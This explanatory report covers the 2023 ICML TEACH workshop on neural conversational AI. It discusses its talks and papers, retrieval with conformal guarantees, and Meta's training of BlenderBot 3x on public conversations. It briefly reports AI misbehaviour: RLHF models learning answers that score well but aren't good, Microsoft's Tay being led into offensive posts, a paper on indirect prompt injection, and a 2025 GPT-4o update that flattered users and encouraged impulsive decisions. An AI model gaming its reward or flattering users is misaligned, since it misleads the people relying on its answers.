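# The TEACH workshop on neural conversational AI at ICML 2023

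## What was the TEACH workshop, and why was it held in 2023?

The TEACH workshop was a one-day research meeting about chatbots, programs that converse with people in ordinary language. It took place in Honolulu on Saturday 29 July 2023, the last day of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the largest conferences in the field. Its formal name was the Neural Conversational AI Workshop. "TEACH" came from the subtitle, which listed the qualities chatbots still needed: trustworthy, enhanced, adaptable, capable and human-centric. The programme had seven invited talks and 22 accepted papers.

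The workshop's timing had much to do with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, in November 2022. Google followed with its own chatbot, Bard, in the spring of 2023. Researchers who had spent years on dialogue systems had to work out which of their problems these products had solved.

### How the chatbots of 2023 worked

ChatGPT and Bard each ran on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict text in units called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in a training passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that came next more probable. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Nobody specifies particular skills in this training procedure, but *Teaching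 Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) notes that models such as GPT-4 still learn basic arithmetic.

A model trained only to continue text may well follow a question with more questions, so developers train it further for conversation. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate sample answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers train the LLM to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Because the score only approximates what people want, the LLM can learn to produce answers that score highly but aren't good. This problem was prominent enough in 2023 to be the subject of one of the conference's four main invited talks. AIhub's *What's coming up at #ICML2023?* (2023) lists the talk, by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, on "proxy objectives" in RLHF.

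Neither stage of training guarantees that an answer is true. Through prediction, the model learns to produce text that resembles its training data, and raters favour answers that look right to them. An LLM can therefore produce a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by its sources.

### What the organisers thought was missing

Seven researchers organised the workshop: Hyundong Cho, Nayeon Lee, Ninareh Mehrabi, Hsuan Su, Jonathan May, Hung-yi Lee and Ahmad Beirami. In their statement of aims, which ICML published with the conference schedule, they compared two kinds of product.

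The organisers thought the new chatbots were fluent but often had no reliable source for what they wrote, made factual errors, and did not work dependably with other software. They believed these weaknesses limited the chatbots "to mostly creative endeavors". Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant had roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They could call their makers' own services through APIs, the interfaces programs use to send requests to each other, but they handled a narrow range of requests, most of them completed in a single exchange. An assistant with the strengths of both seemed to the organisers "tantalizingly close", and they wanted machine learning researchers and dialogue researchers to work out together what obstacles remained.

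They divided the remaining work into four areas.

- Model enhancement: new methods for improving dialogue models now that LLMs existed, and ways of getting the data those methods need.
- Adaptation: keeping a model's knowledge up to date, teaching it to use tools and APIs, learning continually from conversations, and fitting a chatbot to one user's preferences or to a specialised purpose.
- Trustworthiness and evaluation: estimating how a chatbot will perform in real use without paying for human evaluation every time, defining and measuring robustness, fairness, safety and fidelity, deciding how a model should respond to sensitive topics or abuse, and stopping private information from leaking out of conversations.
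- Human-centric capabilities: images, video and audio as well as text, conversations among several people, and languages other than the dominant ones.

The third area is much longer than the others. It is also the one where improving the language model does not automatically solve the problem. A more fluent chatbot may be harder to evaluate because its mistakes are harder to spot.

### The programme and the speakers

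The workshop ran from 9:00 to 17:15. ICML's programme lists 45 minutes for each invited speaker and two half-hour sessions for posters and demonstrations, but no panel discussion. Three of the speakers worked at companies and four at universities.

| Speaker | Institution in 2023 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| João Sedoc | New York University | Evaluation of conversational agents |
| Jason Weston | Meta AI | Learning from conversations with the public |
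| Emily Dinan | DeepMind | A dialogue agent for the board game Diplomacy |
| Zhou Yu | Columbia University | Long-term memory and factuality in LLMs |
| Arvind Neelakantan | OpenAI | Embeddings and retrieval-augmented generation |
| Pascale Fung | Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | Safer generative conversational AI |
| Marilyn Walker | University of California, Santa Cruz | Control over what a chatbot's utterances do |

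Neelakantan fell ill and could not give his talk on embeddings and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). With his permission, the organisers posted an earlier talk from the Oxford ML school, which he said covered mostly the same material. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text, so that a computer can find passages with similar meanings. RAG uses embeddings to find relevant passages, then has the model answer from them.

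Three of the seven talks, those by Yu, Neelakantan and Fung, dealt directly with false answers. None of the seven focused mainly on speech, images or multilingual dialogue, although the organisers had given those topics their own area. Posters covered speech and images, but no accepted paper's title mentions multilingual dialogue.

### What the submission rules allowed

The Neural Conversational AI Workshop's *Call for Papers* (2023) asked for short papers of up to four pages or long papers of up to eight, by late May. Reviewing was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. The Neural Conversational AI Workshop (2023) also invited demonstrations of working systems, from early prototypes to finished products. Each demonstration needed two pages and a video of at most two minutes. The organisers especially welcomed systems that other researchers could use freely,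 and they ruled out sales and marketing.

The workshop was non-archival, so acceptance did not count as formal publication and authors could publish the same work elsewhere. They could also submit papers that were under review at other conferences or already published. The organisers promised to prefer original work for oral presentations, but the final programme has no slots for contributed talks, and ICML lists all 22 papers as posters.

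Because of these rules, the list of papers is poor evidence that the workshop brought about any particular result, though it is good evidence of what researchers were doing in the first half of 2023 and thought relevant to chatbots. *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) described a system that the team had first made public in February, three months before the deadline, and appeared later that year at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) continued work that the workshop had accepted under the title *Can Chatbots "Understand"?*, and came out at ICML in 2024. Three of the accepted papers also have at least one organiser as an author.

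At least two papers won a Best Paper Award. PRECISE (2023), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, announced one for TRAC, a method for making retrieval-based answers more trustworthy. *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* won the other, according to its first author, Zihao Wang.

### An earlier workshop in 2021

The call for papers describes the event as the "2nd Workshop" and does not name the first. The first was probably *Neural Conversational AI: Bridging the Gap Between Research and Real World*, or NeuCAIR, held at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The two events share the series name, and their statements of aims end in almost the same words, with the hope of finding "concrete research directions" for "the next generation of digital assistants".

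The two workshops also had people in common. ICLR's *Workshops* (2021) names nine organisers for NeuCAIR. One of them, Beirami, helped to organise the 2023 event, and two others, Sedoc and Yu, were invited speakers there. Dinan spoke at both workshops. All this makes the connection very probable, but it is still an inference.

If it is right, the two statements show how much the field's expectations changed in two years. In 2021 commercial assistants still used a chain of separate components to interpret the user's words, track the state of the conversation, choose what to do next and word the reply. The organisers argued that this design limited assistants and that neural networks trained to do the whole job should replace it, but conceded that such networks were "still far from shippable in the real world". By 2023 millions of people were using neural chatbots, so nobody needed to argue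 for them.

The open problems changed much less; ChatGPT had made the old ones urgent but had solved few of them. ICLR's *Neural Conversational AI* lists three for 2021: grounding in external systems, safety and robustness, and continual learning. All three return in 2023, with grounding and continual learning mostly under adaptation and safety under trustworthiness. The 2023 organisers added the cost of human evaluation, leaks of private information, conversations among several people, and multilingual dialogue. Evaluation was new only as a heading, since Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University had already argued at NeuCAIR that the field needed more reliable metrics.

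### The accepted papers

This report groups the papers below under the organisers' four headings, though several would fit under more than one. The organisers did not publish the papers in these groups. The Neural Conversational AI Workshop's *Accepted Papers* (2023) has the same 22 papers as ICML's list, two under different titles.

| Area | Papers | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Model enhancement | 5 | Arithmetic in small models; meaning in models trained on programs; examples in a prompt as cues to memory; algorithmic reasoning in an interactive setting; compositional problems |
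| Adaptation | 3 | Planning in Minecraft; automated machine learning (AutoML-GPT); scripted chatbots (LMQL Chat) |
| Trustworthiness and evaluation | 8 | Trustworthy retrieval (TRAC); conformal prediction; indirect prompt injection; reliability (DiversiGATE); model diagnostics (LLM2Loss); moral reasoning; robustness; bias |
| Human-centric capabilities | 6 | Sharing images; real-time situated interaction; moderating online discussions; a Rubik's Cube tutor; coding by voice; a spoken mathematics tutor for children |

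More papers addressed trustworthiness than any other topic, and it had also been the subject of the most questions. Fewer papers covered capability and tools, and some of those had little to do with conversation, dealing instead with what a language model can learn and what a developer has to build around it.

Lee and colleagues took up the organisers' question about data in a very small setting. They trained a model with 10.6 million parameters, tiny even by the standards of 2023, to add numbers, and found that the way they wrote the sums mattered a great deal. Take 128 + 367 = 495. A model that writes from left to right must produce the 4 first, but whether the digit should be 4 or 5 depends on carries that start at the other end. Counting positions from the right, each digit of a sum is

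s_i = (a_i + b_i + c_i) mod 10,

where a_i and b_i are the digits to be added and c_i is the carry from the position before. If the training data give the answer backwards, as 594, the model can work as a schoolchild does: 8 + 7 gives 5 and carry 1, then 2 + 6 + 1 gives 9, then 1 + 3 gives 4. Each step needs only two digits and a carry.

The model reached 100 per cent accuracy when the answers were reversed, but never with ordinary notation. It needed even fewer examples when the training data also spelled out the intermediate steps. The models did well on numbers of the lengths they had trained on and badly on longer ones. When Lee and colleagues left a single length out of the training data, the model struggled with that length too. They concluded that it had learned more than a memorised table but not a general method of addition. Experiments at this scale reveal little about the limits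 of much larger models, but they show that the same facts can be easy or hard to learn depending on the order in which a model must write them down.

Jin and Rinard asked whether next-token prediction can teach a model anything about what text means. Critics had argued that models trained this way only reproduce surface statistics. The dispute is hard to settle with ordinary language because people disagree about what meaning is, so the two researchers used a programming language, where a program's meaning is what it does when it runs. Their programs moved a robot around an eight-by-eight grid with five commands, such as "move" and "turnLeft". Each training example contained five starting grids, the five resulting grids and a program that turned each starting grid into its result. The training data never included the positions in between.

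After training on 500,000 such programs, the model wrote a correct one for 92.4 per cent of new test cases. Jin and Rinard then trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle from the model's internal activity as it wrote. The best probe scored 82.3 per cent across the three features. However, the model might have merely stored the commands, with the probe itself learning to work out their effects. To test this, Jin and Rinard trained new probes on altered meanings for the same commands. If the probes were doing the work themselves, the new ones should have scored about as well, but they did worse. This is fair evidence against the claim that prediction alone can never lead a model to represent meaning. But the programs used only five commands, without loops or conditions, and are much simpler than a conversation, so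 the result does not settle the question in the workshop title of whether chatbots "understand".

Other groups worked on the software around the model. Luca Beurer-Kellner, Marc Fischer and Martin Vechev presented LMQL Chat, a tool for writing scripted chatbots. It builds on LMQL, a query language for LLMs. *Prompting Is Programming* (2022) reports that LMQL programs cut computing costs by up to 80 per cent in its case studies. Eda Okur and colleagues assessed how well a system for tutoring children in mathematics at home could understand their speech.

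Wang and colleagues went furthest towards an assistant that acts. Their system, DEPS, plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools. To obtain a diamond, a player must complete at least 13 sub-goals in the right order, and an LLM that writes the whole plan in advance usually gets something wrong. In DEPS, the LLM proposes a plan and a separate controller tries to carry it out. When a step fails, another component describes the situation in words, for example that the player holds only a wooden pickaxe. The LLM then explains what was wrong with the plan and revises it. If several sub-goals are possible, a trained selector picks the one it estimates will be quickest to reach. The prompt is written as a dialogue so that each failure report can be added as a new turn.

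On 71 tasks, DEPS succeeded 48.56 per cent of the time on average, against 25.77 per cent for the best competing planner. Much of the gain came from revising plans. On the basic tasks, the success rate was 28.6 per cent without revision and 79.8 per cent with it. The abstract that Wang and colleagues presented at the workshop describes an agent that can "robustly accomplish 70+ Minecraft tasks". That description is generous, since DEPS found a diamond in only 0.59 per cent of attempts. The main obstacle to finding diamonds was the controller, the part of the system that moved through the landscape, rather than the LLM's plans. In a text-only version of the game, which needs no controller, Wang and colleagues measured a 50 per cent success rate on the same task.

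That weakness remained in 2025, when *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested leading Minecraft agents on a benchmark built from 3,452 elementary tasks and found that they struggled as the tasks became more varied and complex. DEPS had described explicit step-by-step planning as a likely bottleneck and suggested training planning and action together in one model. Game-TARS, a 2025 agent that Wang lists among his later work, operates the keyboard and mouse directly and roughly doubled the previous best success rate on open-ended Minecraft tasks.

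## How can a chatbot be kept from stating falsehoods?

The three talks on false answers took different approaches. Pascale Fung was concerned that chatbots can give misinformation or harmful opinions in a confident tone. In *Safer Generative ConvAI*, Fung (2023) called the expressive power of these systems and their undesirable behaviour "two sides of the same coin", and announced recent work on reducing hallucination, misinformation and toxicity. If Fung is right, developers can't expect better writing alone to cure hallucination, and crudely restricting what the model may write would reduce the fluency and variety that people value.

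The abstract for Zhou Yu's talk described a chatbot that can keep track of a very long conversation. It also described applying RLHF to faithfulness, which is how closely an answer follows the material it should be based on. This training presumably needs raters who check each answer against its source.

### A chatbot with a memory

The half of Yu's abstract about memory closely matches *Stateful Memory-Augmented Transformers for Efficient Dialogue Modeling* (Wu and Yu, 2022), and the talk probably drew on that paper. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind LLMs, compares every token in its input with every other, so doubling the length of a conversation roughly quadruples the computation. Developers therefore cut the input short. BlenderBot, a chatbot from Meta, kept only the last 128 tokens.

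Wu and Yu added a fixed number of memory slots, each holding a list of numbers. At every turn the network reads from the slots while it processes the new text, and at the same time it works out new candidate contents for them. A gate then decides how much of each slot to overwrite:

M_(t+1) = z_t × M′_(t+1) + (1 − z_t) × M_t

Here M_t is the slot's current content, M′_(t+1) is the candidate, and z_t is the gate, a number between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 preserves the old content. To teach the network what to store, Wu and Yu fed it documents in segments and hid 30 per cent of the words. If a hidden name had appeared only in an earlier segment, the network had to recover it from the memory.

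Wu and Yu tested the model on recorded conversations of about 60 turns over five sessions. With 128 memory slots and 128 tokens of recent text, it scored a perplexity of 12.41. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the words people used, so lower is better. A comparison model given 2,048 tokens scored 12.52 and took 11.15 times as long. On a dataset of shorter chats, most of the benefit disappeared when they wiped the memory.

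None of these tests measured whether a chatbot's statements were true. A chatbot that has lost the start of a conversation may contradict it or invent what the user said. A memory could help with that, but it cannot supply a fact that nobody has mentioned.

### Retrieval and its two weak points

RAG can supply such facts. Arvind Neelakantan's talk was to cover embeddings for search, clustering and classification, then their use in retrieval. To compare a question with a stored passage, a typical retriever multiplies their embeddings position by position and adds up the results. A higher total, called the inner product, means a better match.

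RAG can go wrong in two places, as Li, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *TRAQ*, point out. The retriever may fetch a passage that has nothing to do with the question, or the LLM may give a wrong answer although the right passage is in front of it. Retrieval errors are common. Li and colleagues trained a retriever on biomedical questions and a collection of 56,795 passages, and it placed the relevant passage among its top 20 results only 75.7 per cent of the time on test questions. (A retrieved page may also contain hostile instructions, but that is a matter of security.)

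Li and colleagues' method, called TRAC at the workshop and later renamed TRAQ, gives the user a set of answers and a statistical guarantee about how often such sets contain a correct one. They did not try to repair either part. The numbers below come from the later version and may differ from those on the workshop poster.

### How conformal prediction works

The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a general technique that works with almost any model. The developer needs a calibration set, a collection of questions with known answers that were not used in training. The developer also needs a score that measures how badly an answer fits a question, so a lower score means a better fit.

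1. Choose an acceptable error rate, α. For 90 per cent coverage, α is 0.1.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer to each of the N calibration questions, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Take as the threshold the score at position ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new question, return every candidate answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

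If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to land at any of the N + 1 positions in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands at or below position k is therefore at least k/(N + 1), and the threshold formula sets k so that this chance is at least 1 − α. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor, although its sets will be larger.

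### TRAC step by step

TRAC applies the procedure once to the passages and once to the answers. It divides the permitted error between them, so that α = α_Ret + α_LLM.

Each passage's score is the negative of the inner product. TRAC keeps every passage in the retriever's top 20 that scores at or below the passage threshold.

Answers are harder to score because the same answer can be worded in many ways. "Paris is the capital of France" and "France has Paris as its capital" mean the same thing, and a model that assigns the fact a high probability may still split that probability between the two wordings. TRAC therefore has the LLM write 30 answers for each passage it has kept, and groups those with the same meaning. If 24 of the 30 fall into one group, that meaning has a confidence of 24/30, or 0.8. The score is the negative of the confidence. TRAC doesn't use the model's internal probabilities,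 so it also works with commercial models that don't provide them.

Finally, TRAC combines the answers from all the passages and removes duplicates. The combined set can lack a correct answer only if the relevant passage is missing from the passage set, or if the correct answer is missing from the answers to that passage. The chance that at least one of these happens is no greater than the sum of the two chances, so

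Pr(a correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − (α_Ret + α_LLM) = 1 − α.

With 300 calibration questions, the number Li and colleagues used, and α = 0.1 split equally, each part has an error budget of 0.05. Since 0.95 × 301 = 285.95, which rounds up to 286, the passage threshold is the 286th smallest of the 300 passage scores, and the answer threshold is the 286th smallest of the 300 answer scores. If the answer threshold were −0.1, TRAC would keep every meaning that appeared in at least three of the 30 samples. A system with only one part to calibrate could use the 271st smallest score. Calibrating two parts requires higher thresholds, which produce larger sets.

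When the retriever is strong and the LLM is weak, giving the LLM more of the error budget can make the final sets smaller than an equal split would. TRAC searches for a good split on a separate group of questions using Bayesian optimisation. This method tries a few settings and uses the results to choose which to try next.

### What the user receives

Li and colleagues tested the method on three general question-answering datasets and a biomedical one, BioASQ. They drew 1,000 questions from each: 300 for calibration, 300 for choosing the split and 400 for testing. The LLMs were GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Llama-2-7B. Average coverage met or exceeded the level they had set. At 80 and 90 per cent coverage, searching for a good split made the sets 16.2 per cent smaller on average.

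The sets still grew quickly as the demands rose. The table gives the average number of different meanings in a set.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5, 80% coverage | GPT-3.5, 90% coverage | Llama-2, 80% coverage | Llama-2, 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 4.4 | 8.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Natural Questions | 6.1 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 14.2 |
| TriviaQA | 3.7 | 5.9 | 15.1 | 117.9 |
| SQuAD | 6.2 | 12.6 | 9.5 | 15.1 |

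Lowering the permitted error from 20 to 10 per cent doubled the number of meanings on BioASQ. The 118 meanings for Llama-2 on TriviaQA would be useless, although the guarantee holds for them too.

For example, one test question was who played in the film *A Star Is Born* with Judy Garland. James Mason is a correct answer. Standard RAG produced Gary Busey, Judy Garland and Barbra Streisand. Busey and Streisand were in the 1976 remake, so the retriever had probably found a passage about the wrong film. TRAC returned a set of five names: Judy Garland, James Mason, Lady Gaga, Sid Luft and Danny Kaye. This set includes Mason, but the other four names are wrong, and one is the actress named in the question. Nothing in the set distinguishes Mason from the others, so a user who didn't already know the answer would have little way to identify it.

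The extra work is also considerable. Li and colleagues say around 15 passages is usual, so taking 30 samples for each means generating about 450 answers to one question.

### How far the guarantee reaches

A promise of 90 per cent coverage refers to an average over all questions. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) explains that the general method cannot give the same assurance for every individual input. A system could cover 97.5 per cent of the easier four-fifths of its questions and only 60 per cent of the hardest fifth, and still have 90 per cent coverage overall. A developer who knows the categories of question in advance can calibrate each one separately, but needs enough labelled examples in every category.

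The average is also over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, and an unlucky draw gives lower coverage. Li and colleagues offer a stricter version that meets the target with 90 per cent confidence for the set actually drawn. On BioASQ at 90 per cent coverage, this version raises the average number of meanings from 8.9 to 16.3.

The choice of test questions matters more, because the proof assumes that the relevant passage is in the top 20 and that a correct answer is among the 30 samples. Li and colleagues kept only questions that met both conditions. Their biomedical retriever missed the relevant passage about a quarter of the time, so the proof would not apply to many questions from ordinary users. The LLM sometimes answers correctly from an irrelevant passage, so coverage on those questions could be above zero, but nobody can guarantee a particular level. For cases where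 the LLM fails even with the right passage, Li and colleagues propose adding "I do not know" to the set. They trained a classifier to recognise such cases, and it was right 95 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5.

They also marked leniently, counting an answer as correct if it scored above 0.3 on Rouge-1, a measure of how many words two texts share. "James Dean" would pass for "James Mason", because half of the words match. The coverage figures therefore measure how often a set contained something worded fairly like the right answer, which can overstate how often it contained the truth.

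### Set size as a warning

The size of a set may be more useful to a chatbot than the set itself. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in another workshop paper, *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, using multiple-choice questions, where it is easiest to measure. They gave LLaMA-13B, an openly available model, four-choice questions from 16 subjects of the MMLU benchmark. They scored each answer as one minus the probability that the model assigned to it, averaged over ten versions of the prompt. For each subject, they calibrated on half of the questions and tested on the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits.

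Coverage reached 90 per cent in every subject, but the sets were large. They averaged 2.4 of the four options in marketing and 3.7 in formal logic, where the method could rule out almost nothing. Accuracy fell steadily as the sets grew. When the set held a single answer, that answer was correct close to 90 per cent of the time in most subjects, well above the model's ordinary accuracy. A developer could let a chatbot answer when the set is small and pass the other questions to a person, as Kumar and colleagues suggest for disease screening.

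They also tested calibration on questions from a different subject. Thresholds set on high school computer science gave only about 83 per cent coverage on business ethics, so the error rate rose from one in ten to about one in six. The difference was smaller between similar subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge. This is a serious problem for a public chatbot, whose users may ask about anything and change their interests from month to month. Campos and colleagues consider it unrealistic for many language tasks to assume that calibration and test data are interchangeable. They describe newer methods that do not need this assumption, but the coverage these methods promise falls as the two kinds of data become less alike.

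In *DiversiGATE*, Imani, Beyram and Shrivastava (2023), of Microsoft Research and ModelFarm.ai, had GPT-3 answer each school mathematics problem 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and chose the final answer by majority vote. This raised accuracy from 54.8 to 61.8 per cent, but it does not guarantee that an answer is correct.

### Hallucination and conformal methods since 2023

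False answers remained a problem after the models of 2023 went out of use. Campos and colleagues (2024) called hallucinations frequent, and *Prune 'n Predict* (Vishwakarma, Mishler and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that LLMs are often overconfident when they are wrong.

LLMs may state falsehoods partly because they write one token at a time. Kumar and colleagues, citing the AI researcher Yann LeCun, note that this gives a model more chances to make a factual error as its text gets longer. If each of 100 steps had an independent 1 per cent chance of error, only about 37 per cent of texts would be free of mistakes. This calculation exaggerates the problem for a careful model, because real errors aren't independent and a model can notice and correct a slip. Still, the argument fits what *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues,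 2026) describes in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When the final answer is wrong, the early steps are usually sound, but then the model makes a mistake or loses track of something, and the later steps build on the error.

Newer conformal methods do more with the set than show it to the user. Vishwakarma and colleagues remove the answer choices that fall outside the set and put the shortened question to the model again. They had found that three LLMs did better on 15-option questions as the number of wrong options fell. But the correct answer is sometimes among those removed. Suppose a model gets 60 per cent of questions right and the sets keep the correct answer 95 per cent of the time. To improve on its original score, the model must correctly answer more than 63.2 per cent (0.60 divided by 0.95) of the questions that still include the correct answer. Accuracy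 did improve in their experiments on general knowledge, truthfulness and the choice of software tools, and it improved more when they trained the scoring function to produce small sets. This partly solves the Judy Garland problem, but only where a list of possible answers exists from the start.

Cheung and colleagues apply the technique to written reasoning. A separate program gives each step a risk score, and their method keeps only the steps before the first one that scores above a threshold. They calibrate the threshold so that the kept steps contain an error in at most a chosen share of cases. With 300 calibration examples and a limit of 5 per cent, for instance, the kept steps may contain errors in at most 14 of the examples.

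In one of their examples, a boy has 30 fire, 20 grass and 40 water cards, then loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards. The model correctly found that he began with 90 cards and had 32 water cards left, but it gave the new total as 104 because it did not subtract the lost cards. That step scored 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so the method kept the first two steps and discarded the rest. When the model tried again from that point, it reached the correct total of 96 and the correct answer, that 33 per cent of the cards were water cards.

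Leading models now solve such sums easily, but Cheung and colleagues used them because every step already had a label. With the limit at 5 per cent, their method kept 81.6 per cent of the steps on a set of school mathematics problems. A method that accepts or rejects the whole chain of reasoning kept 77.9 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. Restarting from the kept steps gave more correct answers than the standard alternatives on most of the six datasets. As with TRAC, the limit holds on average, not for each piece of reasoning, and it covers only the errors marked by the people or programs that labelled the data.

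## How can a chatbot learn from the public without being misled or hijacked?

When developers train a chatbot on the public's conversations and ratings, the people who supply them influence how it answers everyone. Many chatbots also read web pages, emails and other documents as they work, so anyone who writes such a document can try to influence what the chatbot does next. Jason Weston's workshop talk was about training on public conversations, and one accepted paper was about hostile instructions in documents.

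### Meta's public experiment

Weston presented BlenderBot 3x, a Meta chatbot trained on "organic" interactions, which are conversations with people who used an earlier version for their own reasons rather than as paid testers. Members of the public bring the topics and hostility that a working chatbot has to handle, whereas paid testers mostly talk about what researchers ask them to. Microsoft encountered the danger of such hostility in 2016, when users got its chatbot Tay to post offensive messages.

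Meta opened the earlier version, BlenderBot 3, to adults in the United States in August 2022. It had 175 billion parameters, could search the internet and kept notes on what users told it. Users agreed to let Meta release their conversations for research, but could untick a box to exclude a conversation. They could give any message a thumbs up or thumbs down, and choose a reason for a thumbs down, such as "off topic" or "rude". A separate safety classifier checked both sides of the conversation, and the chatbot changed the subject if the classifier flagged a message.

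In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) called their programme continual learning, but the model did not change while people were talking to it. Meta collected conversations and trained on them later in large batches, which left time to remove bad material first.

Meta released about 6 million messages. Xu, Ju and colleagues counted more than 353,000 conversations and 155,000 pieces of feedback in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). Their experiments used the conversations up to mid-November 2022, about 5.2 million messages. Users gave a thumbs up to only 2.3 per cent of the chatbot's messages and a thumbs down to 2.2 per cent.

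### Telling helpers from trolls

Xu and colleagues counted a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages. They admitted that the threshold was fairly arbitrary, but adversarial and other conversations differed. They had three paid crowdworkers judge each message in a sample and used the majority judgement.

| | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
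|---|---|---|
| Number of conversations | 167,509 | 60,128 |
| Users' messages judged good | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Users' messages judged inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Chatbot's messages judged good | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Chatbot's messages judged inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |

The ratings were less distorted than the conversations, because people who insulted the chatbot often still rated its replies sincerely. But even sincere ratings were unreliable. Crowdworkers approved of 53 per cent of the replies that users had marked as nonsensical.

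The Meta researchers used cross-validation to find users who rated in bad faith. They trained a classifier on part of the ratings, had it predict the rest, and looked for disagreements. A single disagreement may be an honest mistake, but a user whose ratings often disagree with the predictions is probably careless or hostile, so the researchers could discard everything from that user. Shuster and colleagues reported a test in which half of the users were trolls. Ordinary training produced an error rate of 31 per cent. Removing both suspicious users and suspicious examples reduced it to 12 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for a perfect filter. When there were no trolls, their method raised the error rate only from 4 to 5 per cent.

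### From ratings to a new model

Because users rated so few messages, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model (the second model in RLHF) to label messages good or bad. Trained on 94,428 ratings from the public, it was right 80.7 per cent of the time, or 82.0 per cent after they filtered out unreliable users. Trained on only 22,928 ratings from crowdworkers, it was right 88.8 per cent of the time. This comparison favours the crowdworkers, since their judgements also served as the correct answers in the test, but the public's ratings clearly needed to be supplemented with paid ones.

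The reward model then labelled the chatbot's past messages, including those that nobody had rated. Xu and colleagues trained BlenderBot to make the good messages more probable and used a method called Cringe loss for the bad ones. For each token of a bad message, this method samples an alternative from the model's more probable tokens and trains the model to prefer it. The updated model wrote new replies, the reward model labelled them, and the cycle repeated. The full-size model went through three rounds.

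The labels made a difference in tests on a version with 3 billion parameters. The reward model rated 83.3 per cent of the original version's replies as good. Training on everything users had written lowered this to 79.0 per cent. Training on the chatbot's own messages, sorted by the reward model, raised it to 90.4 per cent, and a second round raised it to 94.5 per cent. These gains are probably exaggerated, because the same reward model selected the training examples and scored the results. A more independent measure, word overlap with replies that experts had approved or written, rose only from 16.5 to 17.8.

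### Was BlenderBot 3x better?

Crowdworkers judged 94.4 per cent of the full-size new model's replies good, against 85.3 per cent for BlenderBot 3, and the share they found inappropriate fell from 1.3 to 0.4 per cent. The test used 213 conversations that Xu and colleagues had selected as safe, so it did not measure how the model handled abuse. Members of the public also preferred the new version, giving a thumbs up to 3.47 per cent of its replies, against 2.12 per cent for the old one.

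The chatbot needed separate training to handle abuse, because rewarding good replies did not make the small version safer. In the most hostile conversations, its share of safe replies fell from 64.2 to 59.8 per cent. Xu and colleagues then taught it to respond to unsafe messages with a stock sentence suggesting another subject. That made it almost perfectly safe, but it also changed the subject in harmless conversations, and the reward model rated only 39.7 per cent of its replies as good. The team then varied the sentence to fit the topic and added examples of harmless conversations in which changing the subject was wrong. Safety in the most hostile conversations rose to 99.6 per cent, as measured by the team's own classifier, and the share of replies rated as good returned to 90.4 per cent.

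There is less evidence on the safety of the full-size model in public use. Users marked 0.07 per cent of its replies as inappropriate, compared with 0.15 per cent for BlenderBot 3. The comparison covered 957 conversations in all, so these percentages probably represent a few messages.

Xu and colleagues acknowledged that BlenderBot 3x still wrote inappropriate things when provoked, and that its most common faults were nonsensical and off-topic replies. Members of the public marked slightly more of its replies as nonsensical than the old version's. The researchers also found that users' hostility depended on more than the model. Users were much less hostile in a small trial before the press reported on BlenderBot 3. After the launch, many wanted to argue about politics or about Meta and its chief executive.

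### When sincere users are the problem

Meta's filters removed people whose ratings were out of line with everyone else's, so they offer little protection against a bias that most users share. If people generally prefer replies that agree with them, their ratings will look consistent and trustworthy, and a model trained on those ratings may become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear instead of what is right.

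OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. The company said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

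OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered these ratings generally useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The ratings therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but OpenAI did not estimate how much.

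User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided to release the update. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later described this as the wrong call. It kept using user feedback, but promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, to test for sycophancy, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users like the model.

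### Instructions hidden in what a chatbot reads

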